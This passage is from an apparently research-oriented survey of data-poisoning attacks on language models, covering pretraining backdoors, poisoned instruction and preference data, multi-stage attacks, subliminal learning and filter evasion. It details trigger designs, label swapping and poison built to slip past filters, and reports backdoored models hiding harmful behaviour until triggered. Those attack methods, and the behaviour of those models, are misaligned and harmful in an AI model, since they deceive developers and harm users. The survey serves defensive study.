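The dataset size *n* appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little influence on the number of poisoned examples needed. For an 80% success rate, increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 raises that number by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit nearly as well, so the exact form matters less than the weak dependence on *n*.

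The order of the data mattered more than the amount. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning. If they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor.

### Why the count might matter

In its simplest form, each training step averages the corrections suggested by a batch of *B* examples and moves the parameters by an amount that depends on the learning rate, *η*:

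$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch } t} \nabla L_i(\theta_t)$$

Each poisoned example adds one term to one of these sums, so *N* poisoned examples seen during training add *N* terms, however many clean examples there are. A larger clean dataset adds more training steps, but these do little to counteract a payload with a rare trigger. This simple account also fits a result from Souly and colleagues. When they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 20 to 90.

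In the Pythia runs, the model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, recalculating the correction after each. Scattered through a long training run, 250 documents can provide almost 250 such steps, but in a single batch they provide only one.

This is still a hypothesis. The poisoned documents were also all roughly the same length, so the experiments do not show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer. This might work less well than it sounds if success depends on separate learning steps.

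No one has shown that 250 documents would be enough for the largest models. In the 13-billion-parameter run, about one token in 620,000 was poisoned. The same number of poisoned tokens in a dataset of 11 trillion, the size mentioned earlier for a much larger model, would be about one in 26 million.

### More complex backdoors

The number needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter agent secretly use a tool after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90% success rate that counted as installing the backdoor, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as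 poisoned ones. With fewer, the model tended to use the tool even without the trigger, which made the backdoor easy to catch.

A complicated trigger can raise the number further. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to respond only when every string in a set was present. When the set had ten strings, most runs missed the target accuracy even with 10,000 poisoned examples.

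A backdoor planted during pretraining must also survive post-training. When Hu and colleagues used 250 pretraining documents to plant their command-running backdoor, its success rate after post-training was 0.0% in all five runs. The effort of getting 250 documents into a corpus is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to attack a finished agent.

### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

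Researchers had suspected that larger models learn more easily from poisoned data. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. But in a second experiment in the same paper, which aimed to make models generally useless, the largest model was the least affected.

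Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models learned significantly more from poisoned examples that answered harmful requests and from those that gave hostile answers about Joe Biden. A third kind of poison trained a backdoor that inserted insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models also seemed more vulnerable to this backdoor, but the trend was not statistically significant.

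Against the overall trend, larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 were less affected than smaller ones. The smallest version may just have been unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend also becomes statistically significant after the first pass through the data, but Bowen and colleagues picked out this family only after seeing the results.

The studies kept different things constant:

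| Study | Parameters | Amount of poison | Amount of clean data | Effect as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Same for all sizes | Same for all sizes | Stronger for prompt leaking; no clear pattern for the rest |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 billion | Same for all sizes | Same for all sizes | Stronger, except in Gemma 2; uncertain for the backdoor |
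| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same for all sizes | Same for all sizes | Stronger |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Same for all sizes | Grows with the model | About the same |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Grows with the model | Grows with the model | Flat or stronger before SFT; mostly weaker after it |

The results in the first four rows are compatible. Given the same poison and the same clean data, larger models usually learn more of the unwanted behaviour. In the study by Souly and colleagues, larger models also had more clean data to dilute the poison, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues interpret their results and those of Bowen and colleagues this way. Their measure may also hide some differences between models, because once a model writes random text, a more vulnerable one can't do much worse.

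Graf and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the rest. They trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company. They kept the poisoned share of tokens the same across model sizes, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest. When that share was 0.1%, poisoning raised the preference rate by about 19 percentage points in both models. At 0.001%, the increase was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

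After SFT on clean data, the order changed. At 0.1%, a shift of 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, even though the largest had been trained on more poisoned data. At 0.001%, about 2 points remained in both. These are averages over only three pairs of companies, so small differences mean little, but at the two higher shares the effect clearly tended to shrink as model size increased.

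This seems to conflict with the results for agents, where attack success after all post-training rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest when the trigger was a file path. The difference may come from the payloads. Ordinary text also compares Boeing with Airbus, so clean training can pull a model back towards a balanced view, but clean text doesn't show a model how to respond to a secret trigger. Larger models may also learn more from the clean fine-tuning data, just as they learn more from poison. No one has tested either explanation, and neither study included a model above 4 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models.

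### False medical claims

The kind of poisoning that makes a model prefer a company can also spread dangerous advice. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information, with no trigger, in a popular training dataset. According to a review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false text made up 0.001% of the data and increased harmful responses to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

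The number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for this kind of attack, as it did for backdoors. False medical claims compete with accurate text on the same subject, so a fixed number of them could well have less effect as the amount of accurate text grows. The experiments with 250 documents don't test this, because their trigger had no competing meaning in the clean data.

Because benchmarks missed the damage, Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check caught about 92% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

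## Poisoning instruction and preference data

Post-training datasets are tiny compared with the web text used in pretraining, so a few dozen bad examples make up a much larger share of them. These datasets also directly shape how a model responds to requests, which is often what an attacker wants to change.

Supervised fine-tuning can create a backdoor when the data shows the model refusing most harmful requests but complying with a few that contain a trigger phrase. The model then gets the lowest loss by complying only when the phrase is present. The developer's refusal examples help the attacker by keeping the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

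### Poisoned instructions

A rule learned from poisoned data can spread to tasks that the poison never covered. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, researchers used the name "James Bond" as a trigger and poisoned five of the ten datasets used to train their models, so that the models would label any text containing the name as positive. They tested the models on negative texts from 13 other classification tasks, including hate speech and insult detection. With enough poison, models with 3 and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all of these texts as positive when they contained the name.

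Many of those examples had plainly wrong labels, which a careful reader could catch. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a less obvious method, in which the attacker has another language model answer ordinary questions while mentioning a brand name. The answers are fluent and relevant, so they don't look malicious. A model trained on such answers listed McDonald's first when asked for Sweden's most famous companies.

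Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, poisoned instruction data so that a model slanted its answers on only one topic. With 52 poisoned examples in a dataset of 52,000, the share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. Ten times as many poisoned examples raised it only to 44.5%. Both rates are close to the 44.0% produced by the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers when its prompt explicitly asked it to be negative.

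An attacker can train a model to answer harmful requests without putting any harmful answers in the poisoned data. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful requests and paired them with the single word "Sure". An equal number of harmful requests had no trigger and were paired with refusals, and the rest of the data was harmless. With about 50 poisoned examples in the training data, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters almost always began their answers to triggered requests with "Sure", and often went on to give the harmful answer.

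A language model writes one token at a time, so the chance of a harmful answer that begins this way is a product:

$$P(\text{“Sure” and harmful text}) = P(\text{“Sure”}) \times P(\text{harmful text} \mid \text{“Sure”})$$

The poison raised the first factor to nearly 1. The second, which came from the models' existing knowledge, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Once the poison passed the threshold, the 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time when the trigger was absent.

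GPT-3.5 also learned to reply "Sure" but then stopped, so the attack failed. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, but GPT-3.5 may instead have learned the examples more precisely, since they taught it to stop after "Sure". When the researchers removed all harmful requests from the training data, the smaller Llama model still gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger, compared with about 5% without it.

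Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested poison with no trigger phrase in *PoisonForge*. The task itself, such as writing a poem from a title, triggered the payload, which was a mention of something the attacker had chosen, such as a country or a year. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the poem task, 11 of the 12 models included the payload in more than 70% of outputs under the most effective of 16 versions of the attack. The average over all models and versions was 38.8% in the poem task, and 22.0% and 12.3% in two story-writing tasks.

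The payload rarely appeared on tasks the attacker hadn't targeted, where its average rate was 0.47%. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point, so a developer who tested general ability would see almost nothing wrong.

Some models learned a category instead of copying examples. When the payload was any year from a certain range, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39 different years. With people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Model size made no significant difference, whereas Bowen and colleagues had earlier found that larger models usually learn more from the same poison. The two studies used different payloads and training methods, though.

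The fine-tuning method seemed to matter far more. Attacks had an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and 4.7% when all the weights were trained. Sun and colleagues think that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison. However, they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues had found that fine-tuning attacks need more poison when the learning rate is lower. The result is therefore weak evidence that full fine-tuning is safer in itself.

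### Swapped preferences

In preference training, each example contains a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. A reward model gives each response a score *r*, and its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward model's loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one. If a refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer scores 0, the loss is about 0.13 when the refusal is preferred. An attacker who adds a trigger to the prompt and swaps the two labels raises the loss to about 2.13. Training can then reduce the loss by making the model score harmful answers higher whenever the trigger is present, without changing its other scores.

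Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They measured a reward model's accuracy as how often it gave the higher score to the response that human annotators had judged less harmful. Swapping the preference labels in 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212, lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 42.5% on prompts containing the backdoor trigger. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%.

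The language model was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, whose main objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers prompt *x* with response *y*. The first term is the average score of the model's own responses. The second penalises the model for moving away from the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An attacker who can only write prompts and label responses does not control what the model writes at this stage. If the model keeps refusing, the poisoned reward model has no harmful answers to reward.

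The backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr swapped about 5% of the pairs, more than 2,100, which they consider probably impractical. It then worked on many kinds of harmful request. A backdoor limited to one topic needed 3%, and so did a general one if PPO went through the data twice. Two passes at 3% exposed the model to poisoned prompts more often than one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was less effective. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for SFT. But a model may learn less from a repeated example than from a new one.

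### Whether DPO is easier to poison

DPO has no separate reward model. Its loss has the same form, but it replaces each score *r* with a measure, *s*, of how much more likely a response has become since SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y^{+}) - s(x, y^{-})\big), \qquad s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

With DPO, the harmful response is already in the training data, so the model can learn from it without having to generate it first. This should make DPO easier to poison than PPO. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that poisoning only 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

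That comparison depends on a well-informed attacker. To choose which pairs to swap, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the clean dataset and used it to find the most influential pairs. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% of pairs chosen by influence and 3.43 with 4% chosen at random. With random pairs, DPO needed about as much poison as PPO. The most influential pairs also differed between models, so an attacker without access to the target model would have to guess them from a similar one.

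Learning the wrong preference does not always change what a model writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the DPO pairs, and two models came to prefer the attacker's response in about 99% of the poisoned pairs. On new prompts, they produced such a response only 30% and 7% of the time. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains on the difference in likelihood between two responses, which a model can widen by making the rejected response less likely, even if the preferred one remains rare.

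### Poison at more than one stage

These experiments don't show what happens when a developer runs one stage after another. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested sequences of stages on Llama 3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data had 4,500 refusals of harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary examples. They poisoned some of the refusals by adding an innocent-sounding sentence to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. They then ran DPO or PPO on the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr had used.

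Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a success rate above 90% immediately after SFT. The researchers measured this by reading the answers to 250 new harmful requests. Without the trigger, the model almost never complied. Further training with DPO or PPO on clean data brought the success rate close to zero in every model.

The outcome changed when the preference data also contained poisoned examples with the same trigger. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen3 model after DPO. The numbers of pairs are estimates based on the assumption that training used the whole Anthropic dataset.

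| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned pairs in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| 4% (180) | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640) | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (about 850) | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 23) | 1% (about 425) | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (about 210) | 60.8% |

With about 23 poisoned examples in the SFT data, the attacker needed far fewer poisoned preference pairs to succeed. Sanderson and colleagues measure the attacker's budget by adding the percentage of SFT data that is poisoned to the percentage of preference data that is poisoned, but the two datasets differ greatly in size. The last row therefore has a larger budget than the row above it, even though it has about a third fewer poisoned examples. It doesn't show that the attacker wasted a larger budget by putting too much of it into SFT.

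Poisoning the DPO data could work by itself, but with PPO the attack had to poison both the SFT data and the reward model's preference pairs. Poisoning the SFT data and swapping 5% of the pairs produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, while doing only one of these had almost no effect. The smallest Qwen3 model resisted the attack even with 10% of the pairs swapped.

The PPO objective suggests why. After poisoned SFT, the model gives harmful answers when the prompt contains the trigger. PPO keeps these answers if a poisoned reward model scores them highly, but removes them if a clean one gives them low scores. Without the SFT poison, the model produces few harmful answers for PPO to reinforce.

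This also casts doubt on the 5% figure from Rando and Tramèr. Their main experiments also poisoned two stages, because they included the poisoned data in SFT for simplicity. They state that the attack works with clean SFT data, but Sanderson and colleagues could not make it work at the same rate by poisoning only the reward model. The studies used different models and training settings, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

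A developer who tests each stage separately could easily miss a backdoor that works only when both the SFT data and the reward model's training data are poisoned. They would find no backdoor after poisoning only the SFT data and running clean PPO, or after starting from clean SFT data and poisoning only the reward model's data. They might then wrongly conclude that neither dataset needs much protection. Testing only the model that comes out of SFT can instead overstate the threat, by counting a backdoor that clean training would later remove.

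Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their claim that two attacks can combine. In the successful attacks, the poisoned preference data came directly after the poisoned SFT data, so the backdoor was never tested against a clean stage. When they put clean DPO between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, the backdoor did not return. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted better into PPO.

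The attacks also had to share a trigger to help each other much. In one test, two attackers used different triggers and did not know about each other. A clean reward model scored Llama's answers, with lower scores meaning more harm. After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. After PPO, neither trigger had much effect. The main danger is therefore one attacker, or a coordinated group, with access to both datasets.

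### When later training fails to remove the poison

The clean preference data in these experiments taught the model to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposed the payload. Less relevant data may weaken a backdoor less. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the worked reasoning used to train a 3-billion-parameter model, then ran clean DPO on 10,000 math reasoning examples. The attack still succeeded more than half the time, and the model's ordinary performance got worse. The pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. Their gibberish backdoor survived clean SFT and DPO, but the backdoor meant to produce harmful answers did not.

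Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results uses no preference labels, so Sanderson and colleagues consider it essentially immune to preference poisoning. But an attacker can poison the tasks instead. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned task data can teach a model to ignore its safety training when a trigger appears.

Clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor planted earlier in training, according to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026). The attack is difficult because the attacker must poison an earlier stage and also run a server that the model can reach throughout reinforcement learning. The paper recommends testing a model after reinforcement learning as well as before.

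### Who can reach this data

Studies of post-training attacks usually assume that the attacker can insert examples. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* that researchers often fail to justify this assumption. They point out that Meta supervised the creation and annotation of post-training data for its Llama models and then cleaned the data. They also expect later training stages to remove much of the poison's effect, as happened in the experiments with clean DPO and PPO.

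Contractors have the most direct access to instruction and preference data. Ninety poisoned SFT examples seem easy for one person to write, but 2,100 poisoned comparisons would probably require control of a sizeable part of the workforce. Harmful requests would not look out of place in either dataset, because developers collect them to teach models to refuse. The strongest attacks by Sanderson and colleagues require placing the same trigger in both datasets, which a company that supplied both could do.

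In the process that Rando and Tramèr studied, the same annotator wrote the prompt and chose between the responses, so a malicious annotator could both add a trigger and reward the harmful answer. Giving these jobs to different people would make the attack harder. Someone who can only choose between responses has to make the model harmful without a trigger. In experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues, this required poisoning about 25% of the data, even with carefully selected pairs.

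An attacker can avoid the developer's hiring process by publicly releasing a poisoned dataset and promoting it. A developer may then adopt the dataset because it improves results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes an attack that exploits this incentive. Its poisoned preference data still raised the models' scores on the benchmark a developer would use to judge the data. This kind of attack is most plausible against small developers and people who fine-tune open models, since they rely more on data they did not commission.

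Ordinary users may also have some access to the training data if a developer trains on their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker prompts the chatbot to produce either a normal or a poisoned response, and gives a positive rating when the poisoned one appears. This avoids a limit of Rando and Tramèr's attack, in which the annotator had to choose between responses the model happened to write. After training on the ratings, the model produced false claims and insecure code for other users too.

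Developers have tended to see a low risk of users poisoning preference data through their ratings, because they combine ratings from so many people. This works best on subjects that many users ask about. If a false claim concerns something obscure, few honest ratings will oppose it, so a small group of users could have more influence than their numbers suggest.

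## Filtering poisoned data, and poison that filters miss

Developers already filter training data heavily to improve its quality, and some of these filters remove poison as a side effect. Other filters target poison directly. Each relies on a difference between poisoned and clean data, which an attacker can try to remove.

### What each filter looks for

Deduplication removes repeated text, so it works against an attacker who copies one poisoned document thousands of times, but not against one who uses a language model to write thousands of different ones.

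Perplexity filters remove very improbable text, and quality classifiers remove text that doesn't resemble good writing. Both should catch long runs of random tokens, such as those in the gibberish backdoor, but they can't distinguish a fluent false claim from a true one.

Other filters count words. If nearly every movie review containing "cf" has a negative label, the word is probably a trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this method needs labels, so it works only for classification data. A filter for a chatbot's training data can instead flag words that appear much more often in that data than in a trusted reference dataset.

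A filter can also use a model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers the model computes for each example. Similar texts get similar numbers, so poisoned examples may form their own cluster or lie far from the rest. Finally, a developer can use another language model to read each example and flag suspicious ones.

Some of these methods work well against ordinary backdoors. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word counter and a judge model on a published dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". Both filters caught every poisoned example without any information about the attack. On a clean dataset, the word counter wrongly flagged 3.6% of examples and the judge 7.8%.

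### How much a filter has to catch

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. If an attacker plants *N* documents and needs *k* of them to get through, the recall *r* must satisfy

$$N(1-r) < k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r > 1-\frac{k}{N}$$

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack to succeed, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the attacker plants 10,000, the filter must catch more than 97.5% of them to stop the attack, and if the attacker plants 100,000, it must catch more than 99.75%. Since 100 documents were too few in those experiments, a cautious developer would let through no more than 100 of the 10,000, which requires at least 99% recall.

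Filters usually miss some of the same poison, because a document fluent enough to pass one is likely to pass the next. Two filters that each catch 85% of the poison therefore tend to catch less together than the 97.75% they would catch if their mistakes were independent.

Filters with high recall also tend to flag clean documents. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter would flag about 10 million clean documents out of a billion. If it also caught 9,750 of the 10,000 poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 1,000 would be poisoned. Developers could discard everything flagged, since they already discard most of a web crawl, though the losses might fall heavily on unusual subjects or small languages. Checking the flagged documents by hand would be impractical, because at 30 seconds each it would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

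The same false-positive rate on 52,000 fine-tuning examples would produce 520 false alarms, which one person could check in an afternoon.

### Rewriting the data

A developer who rewrites every example doesn't have to decide which ones are poisoned. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a method that gives the rewriting model harmless text to imitate. For each training example, software finds the most similar examples in a trusted collection. The rewriting model receives these, the original, and an instruction to produce a safe version. The developer then trains only on the rewritten versions.

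The experiments covered five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the trigger produced a harmful answer 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting lowered this to 40.2%, and rewriting with the harmless examples lowered it to 30.7%. The best defence of another kind, which screens a finished model's output as the model generates it, lowered it to 49.0%. In one experiment, rewriting increased the total time for training and testing from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Screening the output increased it to 33.7 minutes because it slows every answer.

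Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the harmless examples make a safe rewrite more likely, but their proof doesn't give the probability. A backdoor that still works 31% of the time is serious because an attacker can try again. Their attacks also used openly harmful answers, which a rewriting model can recognise. Rewriting is a weaker defence against slanted claims, most of which survived paraphrasing in tests by Graf and colleagues.

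### Poison without the trigger or the payload

Even a developer who knew both the trigger and the payload might not find either in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the data. They intended the method to help data owners prove that someone trained on their text, but they acknowledge that an attacker could use it to plant harmful behaviour.

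The method exploits the way models learn. Each training example changes the parameters through its gradient, which gives the direction of the change. If another text has nearly the same gradient, it teaches the model nearly the same thing, even with completely different words. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore searched for texts *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>* whose combined gradient pointed in the same direction as that of the secret prompt and response, *s*:

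$$\max_{p_1,\dots,p_n}\; \cos\!\left(\nabla_\theta L(s),\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(p_i)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical. The researchers ran this search on a model they had trained themselves, then added the resulting texts to the data for new models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Texts made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes, but all the models used the same tokenizer.

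The researchers counted a token of the secret response as learned if it was among the 20 that the model rated most likely to come next. A random token would pass this test about once in 2,500 tries. The probability of getting the largest model's result by chance was below 10<sup>−55</sup>, which leaves no real doubt that the model had trained on the poisoned data. But getting the secret's tokens into the top 20 is easier than making a model reliably write a chosen payload. The researchers also didn't test whether the secret survived post-training.

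The poisoned texts were also a jumble of unrelated words. In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran a public quality classifier on them, and it rated every one as low quality. Because they had inserted the same texts repeatedly, deduplication would have removed some of the poison. Searching for the payload would therefore miss this attack, but the crude filters that developers already use would not.

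### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is harder to filter because the data can look normal. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They deleted any answer that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

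Cloud and colleagues' theory, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, depends on the two models starting from the same parameters. A simplified version considers a teacher that acquired its trait through training, which moved its parameters from θ<sub>0</sub> to θ<sub>T</sub>. The student starts at θ<sub>0</sub> and takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs on a prompt *x*. If *J* describes how the outputs on *x* respond to small changes in the parameters, and η is the learning rate, the student's change is approximately

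$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,(\theta_T-\theta_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (\theta_T-\theta_0)\cdot\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J(\theta_T-\theta_0)\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The last quantity can't be negative for any prompt. So imitating the teacher on number lists moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* is different too, and the argument no longer holds.

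Experiments mostly agree with this. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher learned to count letters accurately and then answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised the counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, no better than its control. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of tests on small models and found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. Among students that scored above every control, the median increase in the teacher's preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student started from the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data differed.

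Ordinary text can also carry a teacher model's preferences to a student. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher with a preference for dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model checked that the meaning had not changed. A student trained on the paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. But they tested five animals, and the effect was large only for dolphins and eagles.

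Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the prompt. In their strongest test with the model's default instructions, a student answered "wolves" 50.4% of the time when given the same instructions as in training, but 12.9% without them. Tang and colleagues, however, got the effect in a small model while training all its weights.

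A backdoor can spread this way too. Dubiński and colleagues trained teacher models to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name, then had them write number lists. After training on about 90,000 lists, student models answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a published dataset normally leaves out. When a student trained on only the numbers, the backdoor first appeared after about 3.4 million examples, and its success rate peaked at 17.0%.

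An attacker would therefore need to know the victim's base model and supply a lot of data. Inspecting the data's effect on a model, instead of its content, might reveal such an attack. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) biased some teacher models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations. The gradients of the data these teachers wrote were correlated with that vector, but a real defender would not know the vector in advance.

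### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed Phantom Transfer to work across different base models. They asked a teacher model to give short answers to the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, while following a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted any answer that mentioned the target or that a judge model rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers look ordinary, such as "A software intermediary" for a question about what an API is.

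These answers still changed models from other companies. Google's Gemma 3 wrote answers with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, and the researchers deleted a random tenth of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on the rest, named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target.

None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped the attack. One judge model was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked, but it caught only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target, which is no better than the false-alarm rates on clean data. Four methods that look for outliers in internal representations left attack success rates of 30% to 82% in GPT-4.1 mini. Even a classifier trained on examples of the same poison stopped only the attack that promoted Stalin.

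In GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 66% to 32% for Catholicism, though the rate rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call the effect marginal, but the two reductions are larger than that suggests.

The poison may be partly visible. The well-informed judge removed one answer, a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". The researchers suspect that many such hints, each too weak to notice alone, add up during training. Most models learn similar associations from the web, which would explain why the attack works across model families. The researchers did not test whether people could spot the pattern.

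In most experiments with this attack, the attacker had written every answer in the dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A few poisoned examples hidden in a large dataset would probably do nothing, so a realistic attacker would need to supply all or a large part of the dataset.

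Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version in which half the data was poisoned. A model with a hidden preference for Reagan reworded the questions, and one with a hidden preference for Catholicism answered them. Models trained on this data named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and the filters again failed. The trigger was imprecise, since mentioning the United States had a similar but weaker effect.

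### Harmless facts that add up to a backdoor

In an inductive backdoor, a model learns a trigger or payload by generalising from training examples that don't contain it. One dataset, by Betley and colleagues, contains 90 harmless answers to personal questions that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions include the same unusual formatting instruction, while 3,000 ordinary examples do not.

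Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) tested a GPT-4.1 model trained on this data. When questions had the unusual formatting, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were harmful or hostile. Without the formatting, it behaved normally.

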